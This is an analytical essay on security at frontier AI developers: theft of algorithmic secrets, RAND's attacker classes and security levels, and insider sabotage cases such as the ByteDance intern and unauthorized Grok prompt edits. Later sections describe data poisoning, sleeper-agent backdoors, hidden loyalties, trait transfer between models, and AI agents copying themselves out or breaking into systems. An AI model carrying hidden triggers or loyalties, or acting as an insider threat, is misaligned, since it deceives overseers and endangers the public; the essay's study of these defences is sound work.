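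Of these five cases, only the intrusion and the xAI suit are mainly about how a company designs or trains its models, and the xAI claims are allegations. Ding's case and the Pixel case are about hardware. Alfozan's alleged recordings are harder to classify because prosecutors say the meetings concerned OpenAI's partnerships and capabilities, among other things, but have not said publicly whether any recording reveals a training technique.

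Techniques may leak more often than the known cases suggest. An engineer who copies 500 files leaves records on the company's systems that prosecutors can use to show how much was taken. A researcher who describes a method to a friend over dinner leaves no such record, and they may not realize that anything valuable was shared. The known cases also exclude any spy who escaped notice. They show that insiders take, or try to take, valuable material from these companies, but not how often.

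### RAND's 44 routes

Because the public record is so thin, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways an attacker could obtain an algorithmic secret, grouped into nine categories. Most of the 44 come from an earlier RAND report on stealing model weights.

Four of the nine categories describe ordinary computer intrusion. An attacker can run unauthorized code on the company's machines, misuse somebody's login details, undermine the system that controls access, or get around that system, for example by finding a less secure copy of the same data. A fifth category covers attacks through AI systems, such as a coding assistant that reveals confidential code. The sixth is human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion, seduction and getting an accomplice hired. The remaining three are surveillance and other special access to data or networks, physical access to equipment, and attacks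 through suppliers.

A real operation would usually combine several of these routes. In the OpenAI case, for example, prosecutors say an employee used his building access to hide a device that recorded conversations. RAND says its list is not exhaustive. The number 44 also depends on how finely one divides the routes, so it does not measure how exposed a company is.

Six of the routes are new, and RAND added them mainly because people can communicate a secret to one another:

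- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing a secret out of someone in conversation
- watching or listening from outside the premises
- watching or listening from inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- corrupting a model's training data so that the model later helps to leak secrets

The first five of these would be poor ways to steal weights directly. A frontier model's weights fill a file too large to memorize or read aloud, so a thief who bugs a meeting room learns, at best, something that helps with a later attack on the servers. But a bugged conversation may be all the thief needs to steal an algorithmic secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat surveillance as a high-priority threat to secrets, even though it is only a preliminary step in stealing weights.

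A company can also keep model weights on a few well-guarded servers, but it is harder to confine techniques that its researchers use every day. RAND recommends that companies centralize their secrets as far as they can but thinks some spread is unavoidable.

### Five classes of attacker

Whether a route is practical depends on the attacker. RAND uses five classes of attacker from its earlier report and describes each by the largest operation it could mount. All figures are approximate.

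| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
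| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 | Several years | Up to $1 billion |

Besides their larger budgets, class 4 and class 5 attackers can draw on state resources, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, whereas only a handful of operations ever reach class 5. A frontier developer therefore can't assume that a foreign intelligence service would be too busy to target it.

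Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put insiders and criminal groups together in class 3 because defending robustly against either would take a company about the same investment, although the specific defences only partly overlap. A disgruntled employee does not have a million dollars or nine skilled colleagues, but starts with the access that an outside group would have to spend money and time obtaining. RAND's example of such an insider is a senior member of the research team.

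The classification therefore ranks insiders by the cost of defending against them, not by the harm they could do. A senior researcher may already know the company's most valuable technique, which a class 4 attacker might spend a year trying to learn. The classification also assumes that the insider acts alone or with modest help. If an intelligence service recruits an employee, or gets one of its own people hired, the operation combines an insider's access with a state's resources and belongs in a higher class. The company may be unable to tell the difference, because a recorder behind a television looks the same whether an engineer put it there out of curiosity or at a government's request. Prosecutors have not alleged that any government directed Alfozan.

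AI tools may also be making attackers in RAND's lower classes more capable than the class descriptions suggest, because RAND measures an attacker's strength largely by the number and expertise of the people involved. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Alfozan of using AI chatbots to help build and conceal the recorder. He is a trained engineer and might have managed without them, but someone with less skill might have needed the help.

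### What twenty experts can tell us

RAND's judgements about which attackers could use which routes come from 20 specialists. Ten met at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. They completed a structured assessment beforehand, and the researchers interviewed some of them afterwards. The researchers also searched the literature for documented cases of espionage, and later asked participants and people who attended the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for comments.

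The experts judged each route's feasibility on a two-point, yes-or-no scale, and the researchers combined their answers into a score from 1 to 5. The scores therefore show how many experts think an attack is possible, not how easy they think it is, so a route could score 5 even if every expert considered it barely feasible.

With only 20 experts, small differences between scores mean little. If 14 of them said that a certain attacker could use a certain route, the true share of all such experts who agreed could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, even if the 20 were a random sample. They were not, so the real uncertainty is larger. Rating all 44 routes for all five classes also takes 220 separate judgements, and probably no one gave each of them much thought.

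Some of the findings don't depend on exact scores. The experts thought that even class 1 attackers could exploit several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, deception of staff and weaknesses in outside software. These succeed mainly because the company has made a mistake, so the attacker needs little skill. This is plausible even without the panel's judgment, since anyone who finds a working password can use it. A company that prepares for foreign spies but neglects routine security would therefore still be vulnerable to amateurs.

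The experts also worried about suppliers. AI developers rely heavily on open-source software, and RAND reports that attacks through such components scored highly for every class of attacker. Tampering with hardware before it reaches the company scored much lower for the two weakest classes, because it requires physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-running operation. Secrets can also leak when researchers take their laptops home, to conferences and on trips, where the company has little control over who can see the screen or handle the device.

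The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence, the gathering of secrets through personal contact, as the highest-priority threat. They were concerned about accidental leaks as well as deliberate ones. An employee might say too much in a casual conversation, in a conference talk or at a party, and technical controls alone can't prevent this. Four of the five known cases involve current or former employees, which lends some support to the emphasis on people. The cases provide no evidence about accidental leaks, which rarely lead to an arrest or a lawsuit.

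Another reason for caution about that ranking is that RAND describes the participants as experts in security engineering, AI research, AI safety, and hardware and software security, but does not mention counter-intelligence, although it says the report also draws on its writers' experience of intelligence operations. Specialists in computer security may rate human threats highly because they know how often people defeat technical defences, or because they are less familiar with the defences against spies. The participants were also judging what attackers could do, and a feasible method is not necessarily common.

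Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI assistant with broad access to a company's files might show employees information they lack permission to see. In the later OpenAI case, prosecutors say Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. He also allegedly used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. It isn't clear from the published accounts how much he learned from the tools, but his questions left a record that prosecutors are now using against him.

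## What would it take to protect algorithmic secrets?

The defence a company needs depends on who is trying to steal from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISLs), one for each class of attacker they describe. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 4 also takes every measure listed for levels 1 to 3.

The scheme builds on an earlier one for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024). A company that wants to protect its secrets has to secure its models too, because stolen weights can reveal techniques. But it can choose a different level for each, and might protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2 if it thinks spies are mainly after the weights.

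RAND's claims about its security levels become more tentative as the attackers get stronger. It says a company at level 1 can "likely thwart" amateurs. For level 5, it says only that one "could plausibly" claim the company would thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

### Levels 1 and 2: ordinary good practice

Level 1 defends against amateurs, who mostly look for systems left open. Most of its measures come from the scheme for weights, such as encrypting disks and asking for a second proof of identity besides a password. To protect secrets, the company also keeps experimental models off the public internet and runs software that looks for intruders on its laptops and networks. It disables macros, the small programs inside office documents that can carry malicious code. Staff sign confidentiality agreements that explicitly mention algorithmic insights, but few would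 notice much difference in their work.

Level 2 is meant to stop opportunistic professional hackers. The measures are still conventional, but they have to cover the whole company because such an attacker needs only one gap. The company manages phones and laptops centrally so it can erase lost ones, approves browser extensions before researchers install them, and destroys old drives and papers. It bans staff from sending secrets by text message or personal email. It also reviews any plan to train a public model on confidential design notes, since the model might later reveal them. When employees leave, the company removes their access and reminds them of the commitments they made. It teaches current staff how spies might approach them and gives them a way to report security concerns without fear of reprisal.

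The main change to daily work at level 2 is that researchers no longer share sensitive results with the whole company, and managers pass them only to people who need them. RAND says levels 1 and 2 impose a minimal operational burden, but elsewhere it calls this need-to-know practice a meaningful departure from the open culture of many organisations. Both may be true, since the software is cheap and familiar, but researchers who are used to reading each other's work may find the new practice harder to accept.

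### Level 3: compartments and monitoring

Level 3 is meant to protect against criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders. The company classifies its secrets with labels such as "restricted" and "highly restricted", and divides them into compartments. Its computers enforce the labels, for example by blocking the copying of a marked file to an outside storage service. An employee's access to a file depends on their role, project and location, and on the condition of their device. Administrators receive special privileges for one task and lose them when it ends.

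Employees would notice the restrictions at level 3. They can't use their own devices for AI research or plug in a USB stick without permission, and they have to clear their desks and whiteboards. The company screens new hires and randomly checks workspaces. It also uses behavioural monitoring, in which software learns each person's normal activity and raises an alert when something unusual happens, such as someone suddenly opening far more files than usual. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think security-conscious defence contractors already accept similar constraints.

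Level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, but the measures it adds would do little about a recorder like the one in OpenAI's conference room. Behavioural monitoring covers computer use, and window blinds only stop people outside from looking in. A random check might find the device. The most direct measures, a ban on personal electronics in research areas and searches at the exit, appear only at level 4.

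### Levels 4 and 5: defending against states

Level 4 is meant to withstand standard operations by leading intelligence agencies. Nobody can open the most sensitive secrets alone. The systems that use those secrets run on networks with no internet connection, in buildings without Wi-Fi. Programmers do not use AI coding assistants that send their work to an outside supplier. The most sensitive conversations take place in soundproof rooms.

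The rules also affect employees' private lives. Staff need approval for some foreign travel, and must tell the company about relationships that could expose them to pressure. They can work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. Guards may search the bags of staff leaving a secure area. People in powerful roles have to take holidays, because a colleague who covers for them may notice something odd. The company reviews research papers and social media posts that might touch on sensitive work.

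At level 5, only people with a government security clearance, or an equivalent check, may work on the most valuable secrets. They must all be cleared through the same country's system, which would exclude most foreign researchers. They work in isolated facilities built to the standard that American intelligence agencies use for especially sensitive material, and may not discuss the work anywhere else. The company might require them to live on site or next door. It buys equipment for different compartments from different suppliers, so that one compromised supplier doesn't expose everything. The restrictions apply even when a system has failed and needs urgent repair.

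Levels 4 and 5 take a long time to reach. According to RAND, building and accrediting the facilities for level 5 can take years, and a company may need the government's help.

### How compartments work: one training method

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate compartmentalisation with an imaginary company whose researchers have found a training recipe that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. The recipe consists of techniques, the exact settings that make them work, and the internal analysis behind them. Dr Chen, who chooses training data on a different team, needs to know how the recipe performs with different kinds of data.

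With no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it on her laptop. At level 1, the company encrypts and logs their messages, but any employee can still open the recipe, so a thief needs only one employee's password.

To divide the information, the company first asks what each group needs for its work. The research team needs the whole recipe. The engineers who run it need the techniques and settings, but probably not the analysis of why they work or the record of failed experiments. The executives who fund it need to know what it costs and saves, and how strong the evidence is. Chen needs to know only how the recipe's efficiency relates to the data.

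RAND's scenario covers Chen's request. The entries for the other groups apply the same rules to them.

| Group | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | Whole recipe, as members of the team | Whole recipe, if their names are on the compartment's list | Whole recipe, but nobody opens it alone |
| Engineers | What the team's leader thinks they need | Techniques and settings, if their names are on the list | The same, on an isolated network and under two-person control |
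| Executives | A summary of costs and results | A labelled summary, unless their names are on the list | An individually marked summary, which they discuss in a secure room |
| Chen's data team | A summary from the team's leader | A summary that the compartment's owner approves and the system logs | A summary that two people approve, with a unique mark on each copy |

At level 2, Chen asks her manager, who asks the leader of the training team, and the leader sends Chen a short summary. Anyone who breaks into her account gets the summary and her team's files, but not the recipe. This depends on good judgement, since no technical barrier stops the leader from sending everything.

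Level 3 gives each compartment a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents. For example, the training team might be ALPINE and the data team SUMMIT. If an ALPINE researcher sends SUMMIT a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, the summary goes through a channel that records the transfer, and the system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before. An insider who tried to collect secrets by asking several compartments for help would leave a visible pattern.

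At level 4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, so someone who obtains SUMMIT's keys can't read ALPINE's files. Two ALPINE staff must approve the summary. If Chen's copy leaks, its mark identifies the transfer it came from. Her computer tracks any documents she writes using the summary and restricts where she can send them.

RAND exaggerates slightly when it says that an attacker who controlled every SUMMIT server would learn nothing about ALPINE. Chen's summary is on those servers, and an expert who knew which data suited the recipe might be able to guess something about the method.

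At level 5, Chen doesn't even know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who aren't cleared to see technical details. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a physical storage device. To steal from both compartments, a foreign state would have to run a separate operation against each.

Compartments limit how much one thief can take, but they don't stop someone in the ALPINE compartment from stealing its secrets. They also work best when a secret has parts that different people can hold. If the recipe rests on one simple idea that engineers must understand to run it, the company has to trust all of them with that idea. Compartments can also keep information from executives. At level 5, staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one of them, so an executive choosing between two secret projects might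 have to rely on summaries written by the teams seeking funding.

### Why the laptop rule doesn't work for ideas

Nevo and colleagues' scheme for protecting weights requires companies, from level 2 up, to store weights only on servers, never on laptops or other local devices. A thief who steals an engineer's laptop therefore gets no weights. The rule is practical because nobody needs to read the weights, and an engineer can run or modify a model by sending instructions to the server that holds it.

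A technique is useful only to someone who understands it. The company could keep the recipe's code on a server and make researchers view it remotely, but they would still see it on their screens, discuss it in meetings and remember it after they resigned and lost access. This is why the levels for secrets rely so heavily on training, confidentiality agreements and checks on people.

The scheme for weights sets out separate protections for five settings, such as the servers that train a model and those that serve it to customers. Algorithmic secrets move through all five and far beyond them, including into staff messages. An intruder read such messages at OpenAI in 2023, an incident that The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites as a warning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not match each kind of secret with its own safeguard,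 because one secret often exists in several forms at once.

Part of the laptop rule does carry over. From level 3 up, a company's systems can assemble the complete recipe just for the length of a job and remove access afterwards, which leaves fewer complete copies to steal.

### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

The specialists RAND consulted largely agreed on what belongs at levels 1 and 2. They also agreed that secrets need sophisticated compartmentalization and that companies should invest in personnel security, including rules for departing staff.

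They disagreed about physical security. Some of those with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money. Most of those from the intelligence world thought these measures were essential for defending against states.

Past cases partly support the intelligence specialists. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which went undiscovered until 1952. In 2004, Australian agents posing as aid workers planted microphones in East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil. Both targets were governments, but the recorder at OpenAI shows that somebody thought an AI company's conference room was worth bugging too. These cases justify searching rooms and restricting devices, but they provide much less evidence about whether a company should pay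 to block the faint radio signals that computers give off.

The other dispute was about whether protecting the secrets was worth the lost productivity. Both sides mostly agreed that stopping capable attackers required strong security, and that strong security would reduce productivity. More evidence about attacks wouldn't settle the dispute, because the answer depends on what a particular secret is worth and who would be harmed by its loss.

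The panel was much better qualified to judge attacks than to judge how much security measures would hinder research. RAND's list of participants' expertise includes three specialists in human-intelligence attacks, so the panel knew more about spying than RAND's general description suggests. The list has only one person under AI research.

### Does secrecy slow research and end publication?

OpenAI's experience is the best available evidence on how compartments affect a frontier developer, though it all comes from one newspaper investigation. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a July 2025 Financial Times report, based on unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff. Under a system the company called "information tenting", only employees cleared for the reasoning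 model o1 could discuss it in shared office space during its development, and some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the system slowed collaboration and that OpenAI now develops sensitive projects on isolated, offline systems. According to The Decoder, OpenAI told reporters that the changes were part of a broader investment in security and that no particular incident had prompted them.

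According to this account, OpenAI was combining the compartments of level 3 with the isolated systems of level 4. The complaints show that these restrictions have real drawbacks, but not how large they are. The benefits are equally hard to measure. OpenAI kept o1 secret until its release, yet DeepSeek soon matched it. Restrictions like these are easier to justify for a technique that outsiders can't detect in the finished product.

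Even a small slowdown in research matters. If compartments made a company's research 10% slower, after five years it would be half a year behind where it would otherwise have been. A rival six months behind could gain about as much by stealing all the company's techniques once. The slowdown would be certain, whereas the theft might never happen, or might happen several times. Nobody has measured the true slowdown, and 10% is only an illustration. The calculation also covers only the company's position against its rivals and leaves out any harm to the public.

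Publication has already declined for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. A researcher quoted in an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) "cannot imagine" the company releasing the transformer papers today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says some papers may not appear at all, including comparisons unfavorable to the company's Gemini models. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says the laboratory also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

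A legal duty to protect secrets wouldn't have caused any of this, but it could give companies a respectable excuse for more of it. A law would need to distinguish algorithmic secrets from unflattering test results.

Those who favour a duty can reply that the lower levels impose little burden. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices supports this. It recommends that AI companies give each employee the least access necessary, label sensitive information and look for unusual behaviour by staff. Labelling and behavioural monitoring belong to RAND's level 3, so the industry's idea of basic practice goes beyond level 2. The brief also recommends that two or more administrators cooperate on security-critical tasks, a milder version of the two-person access that RAND introduces at level 4. It drew on discussions with member companies' security experts, so it is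 good evidence of what they consider reasonable, but it does not show that every company follows these practices.

The reply is sound but limited. Neither levels 1 and 2 nor the measures RAND adds at level 3 require review of publications, though a company that classifies a technique as secret is unlikely to publish it. But levels 1 and 2 are meant to stop amateurs and opportunists. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about a foreign adversary, which calls for level 4 or 5, where the objection is strongest. Level 3 is the most plausible compromise because it addresses the insiders who appear in most of the known cases, and a company can probably reach it without government help.

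### What a law would have to add

The framework lists what a company would probably need to protect a given secret from a given attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the company to decide which secrets deserve that protection. They don't rank the measures within a level, and they warn against using the lists as a compliance checklist. The lists are also slightly inconsistent. RAND's summary includes formal lists of who may enter each compartment at level 2, but its detailed appendix doesn't include them until level 3. This hardly matters to a security team looking for ideas, but it would matter to a company facing a fine.

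A law would first have to define which secrets it covers. If companies could choose, the cheapest way to comply would be to declare very few. They would also tend to protect profitable secrets, which may not be the dangerous ones. RAND suggests separating general improvements in AI from techniques specific to potentially dangerous capabilities, as one possible boundary between compartments. A legislature could impose its duty only on the second group, where the public interest in secrecy is clearest. But a foreign state that wanted to train powerful models would benefit most from general improvements, so this narrow duty would not cover Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example.

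The law would also have to specify what kind of attacker developers must defend against. Requiring level 5 of everyone would be excessive. In a separate study of seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, RAND warns that overly strict rules could limit innovation and keep out small firms. A spending threshold like the one in the Carnegie paper would exempt most small firms. For developers above the threshold, a legislature could require level 3 within a fixed period and a plan for reaching level 4 if the threat grows. Planning early is worthwhile because the buildings and vetting take so long to arrange.

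Since RAND accepts that some measures can substitute for others, a law should let companies meet its aims in different ways, although this makes compliance harder to judge. RAND based its security levels on expert opinion and documented cases, so a company that followed every item on a list would still need to test whether its defences worked.

Finally, a law would have to protect integrity, which the framework considers only where it affects confidentiality. Some of the framework's measures protect both. At level 4, for example, the company writes its security logs to media that nobody can overwrite, which makes tampering harder to hide. Other measures that protect confidentiality could harm integrity. RAND suggests circulating slightly altered copies of a training recipe so that the company can trace a leak, but an engineer who unknowingly used an altered copy might ruin an expensive training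 run.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives integrity equal weight. It proposes facilities with strictly separated systems, one-way data links, and mathematical checks on the design. These facilities would protect finished models, but much of a developer's safety work happens before a model is finished.

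## What is insider sabotage at an AI developer, and has it happened?

Sabotage is deliberately damaging a system, or covertly altering it, to make it fail or serve another purpose. As with stolen secrets, the case for a legal duty is stronger when the harm reaches people outside the company, for example when an insider disables something that protects them. Ball and Ramakrishnan write of "internal safety-critical systems" but don't define the phrase or say which systems it covers.

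### Which systems are safety-critical?

A system counts as safety-critical here if its failure would remove a protection against severe harm. Five kinds of system at a frontier developer plausibly meet that test, though a statute would need a more exact list.

| System | What it is for | What tampering could do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Finding dangerous abilities or tendencies in a model | The company releases a dangerous model believing it to be safe, or gives a regulator false results |
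| Misuse filters | Blocking requests for help with serious crimes, such as building weapons | Dangerous requests get through, perhaps only for people who know about the gap |
| Monitoring of internal model use | Showing what staff and AI agents do with the company's own models | Someone misuses a powerful unreleased model and nobody receives an alert |
| Access control | Limiting who can read or change weights, training data and code | A thief copies a model, or a saboteur alters the next one |
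| Incident reporting | Getting warnings to people who can act on them, inside and outside the company | Warnings go missing and the failure continues |

Some of these failures would be much easier to notice than others. If a public chatbot's filters stopped working, users would probably post examples within days. But a safety test rigged to pass an unsafe model gives the same result as a fair test of a safe one, and a disabled monitor sends no alerts, just like a working monitor that has found nothing. Systems customers never see may therefore need the most protection.

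Access control supports all the other controls because it limits who can change them. It also protects models that are more dangerous than any on sale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of models that companies use internally, describes versions without safeguards, which staff use for safety research, and models that researchers have trained to cheat or deceive in order to study that behaviour.

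Some safety-critical systems are AI models. According to the same essay, developers may use internal models to look for anomalies and to watch other models for signs of dangerous behaviour. Tampering with one of these models could then weaken the oversight of many others. Similarly, Ball and Ramakrishnan write that a developer might unknowingly use a model with dangerous aims of its own to build new models or to run its insider-threat detection.

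Sabotage of a training run is harder to classify. It usually wastes money without removing any protection, but an insider who altered the training data or code might produce a model with a hidden flaw that every later safeguard would have to handle. A law covering all training would apply to most of the company's work, so lawmakers might limit it to changes that could affect how a finished model behaves.

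### The ByteDance intern

The best-known allegation of sabotage at an AI developer concerns Tian Keyu, a student who interned at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024, and the story became public through social media posts that October. Fortune (2024) reports that the posts described a trainee who planted malicious code in the company's training system, caused up to $10 million in damage, and attended meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless".

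In a statement quoted in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, ByteDance confirmed that the intern had "maliciously interfered" with model training for a research project. But it called the rumours of losses in the millions of dollars, involving more than 8,000 graphics processors, "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*.

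*被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (申妈的朋友圈, 2026), an article in a Chinese technology column, describes a notice that ByteDance sent to all its staff in November 2024. According to the notice, the intern was unhappy with how his team shared out its resources, and in June and July that year he wrote and altered code to attack the team's training tasks. People inside the company told the column that ByteDance at first left the matter to his university. It sued after he repeatedly denied responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours.

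Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that ByteDance demanded 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in costs and a public apology from the former intern, Tian. The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg's coverage. Tian told an interviewer that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He admits this was wrong but describes it as a vigilante act.

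Both accounts describe sabotage, since even in Tian's version he deliberately stopped a colleague's work without permission. They differ on how much he did and why. The reported ruling doesn't settle this, because either closing one program or rewriting a team's training code could breach an internship contract.

Neither account involves a safety-critical system. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which also relays Bloomberg, says ByteDance called it misleading to claim that he had undermined the training of its foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind its products). On the published evidence, the harm was wasted computing and lost research time. The case shows that a company may give very junior people enough access to disrupt model training.

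### The deleted models in Beijing

A less famous Chinese case ended in a prison sentence. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong report, describes how an engineer named Wang deleted 89 terabytes of files in September 2024 from servers his department no longer had permission to use. The files belonged to colleagues who made AI games, and included training material and models they had developed. The deletion ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff stopped it, and it halted the games team's research.

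Wang said he had thought the files were useless. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to let an outside acquaintance use the company's computing power, and concluded that he deleted the files to make room for the acquaintance's model. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. A higher court rejected his appeal on 26 June 2026, according to 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026).

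The published reports don't name the company, and nothing in them suggests that it is a frontier developer or that the deleted files protected anyone. Neither Wang nor Tian seems to have wanted to make a model dangerous. Wang wanted storage space, and Tian, by his own account and his employer's, was unhappy about how people shared resources. A company that looked only for spies and ideological enemies would probably have missed both men.

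### The changes to Grok's instructions

At xAI, changes to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, affected what the public saw. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company writes and the model receives with each conversation. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help, and that the company had reversed it.

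The second change was more conspicuous. On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on the social network X began replying to unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had modified the account's prompt without authorization, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had not gone through the company's normal review. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not alter them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

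If Babuschkin is right that the employee was trying to help, the February change is a poor example of sabotage. The May change fits the definition better, since someone covertly made the system serve a purpose of their own. But xAI did not name the person or explain the motive, and its statement included no evidence that outsiders could check. It was also convenient for xAI to call the change unauthorized, because its owner had publicly made similar claims about South Africa.

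Outsiders can't tell from a model's answers whether an insider sabotaged it or the company made a mistake. In July 2025, Grok posted praise of Hitler, which xAI blamed on a faulty update rather than a rogue employee.

Whether the system was safety-critical depends on whether "system" means the prompt or the review process for changing it. Instructions about politics don't protect anyone from severe harm, although companies also use system prompts to tell models what to refuse. The review process is more plausibly safety-critical, because it controls who can change a product that millions of people use. Publishing the prompts would help outsiders notice another change of this kind, but not a change to the model itself.

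### Hidden triggers and hidden loyalties

Researchers worry most about sabotage in which an insider interferes with a model's training so that it secretly serves somebody. The change would survive the company's safety tests, and later models would inherit it. There is no publicly known example of this.

The secret behaviour could take two forms. A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until it meets a particular word or situation, then does something its developer never intended. A model with a hidden loyalty favours a particular person or organisation whenever it can, and hides this. A hidden loyalty would be more useful to a saboteur, who wouldn't have to foresee every occasion for using it. It is also harder to create, because the model has to work out what would help that person or organisation and when it is safe to act.

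In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a small group could build secret loyalties into AI systems that governments and armed forces later rely on, and then use those systems to seize power. The group might include the head of the company, whom a programme that monitored only junior staff would miss.

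Experiments support parts of this story. One is that a saboteur may not need to corrupt much data. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 study in which as few as 100 "poisoned examples" could manipulate the output of a model trained to follow instructions. In 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a trigger in models of four sizes, using about 250 documents for each. The largest had 13 billion parameters, or learned numbers. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and frontier models are probably much larger, so the result shows that a small amount of bad data can matter but not that it could create a loyal agent.

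A hidden trigger can also survive safety training. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained "sleeper agents", including a model that wrote secure computer code when told the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses when told it was 2024. The behaviour persisted after standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. One training method, which uses examples that provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught the model to hide the behaviour better. The researchers tried particular training methods, not every possible test, so AI Frontiers overstates the result when it says that sleeper agents "pass all safety tests". The researchers also had full control of the training, and no colleagues were trying to catch them.

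There is less evidence on whether one model can pass a flaw to the next. A developer might use a model to write its successor's training data, grade its answers or help write its code, and a flaw could spread through any of these. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, though the lists never mentioned them. The preference did not transfer when the two models had started from different base models. Successive versions of one product may share a base model, so a trait could pass between them, but a new generation trained from scratch might not pick it up.

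Nobody has shown in these experiments that an insider could hide a broad loyalty from a working security team, or that such a loyalty would last through several generations of a commercial model. AI Frontiers warns that corruption "could cascade through every subsequent model", but this is a prediction. New data, new methods and repeated testing might remove a planted behaviour, or might leave it in place because nobody knows what to look for. The behaviour might not need to last if a saboteur only had to use it once, at the right moment.

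An outsider could also plant such a flaw. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that malicious messages can enter a model's training data with or without the developer's knowledge, and much of that data comes from the public internet. An insider has the advantage of knowing which data the company will use and how it will test the model. According to AI Frontiers, saboteurs would probably target models during development and testing. Staff change models often at those stages, so one more change might attract little attention.

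### Why count AI agents as insiders?

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer, such as writing code or running experiments, with limited supervision. It needs access to the company's systems to do this, so it can cause many of the same harms as a trusted employee. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that an internally deployed model could become an insider threat, for example by trying to copy itself out of the company. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also treats theft or sabotage by a model as an insider threat.

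An AI agent might do harm because an outsider tricked it with instructions hidden in a web page, because an employee tampered with it, or because it learned in training to pursue a goal its developer did not intend. A security team may be unable to tell which has happened, but it can limit the damage the same way in each case, by restricting what the agent can reach and requiring approval for important changes. This is a good practical reason to put agents and employees under one set of rules. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems without authorization during security tests.

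AI agents are only partly comparable to employees. Background checks and the threat of prison don't work on agents, but a company can test an agent thousands of times before giving it any access and can record everything it does. Many copies of the same agent may also share a flaw, whereas a company's employees are unlikely to all turn against it at once. "Sabotage" may be the wrong word when no person intended the harm. A law that defines insiders to include agents should specify which duties apply to people, which apply to software, and who is responsible for an agent's actions.

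### What can so few cases show?

The public record contains four incidents at three companies, and none clearly involves sabotage of a system that protected people from severe harm. This does not show that such sabotage is rare, because the company was not the first to tell the public about any of the four. Social media rumours exposed the ByteDance case, prosecutors publicized the one in Beijing, and users noticed both changes to Grok.

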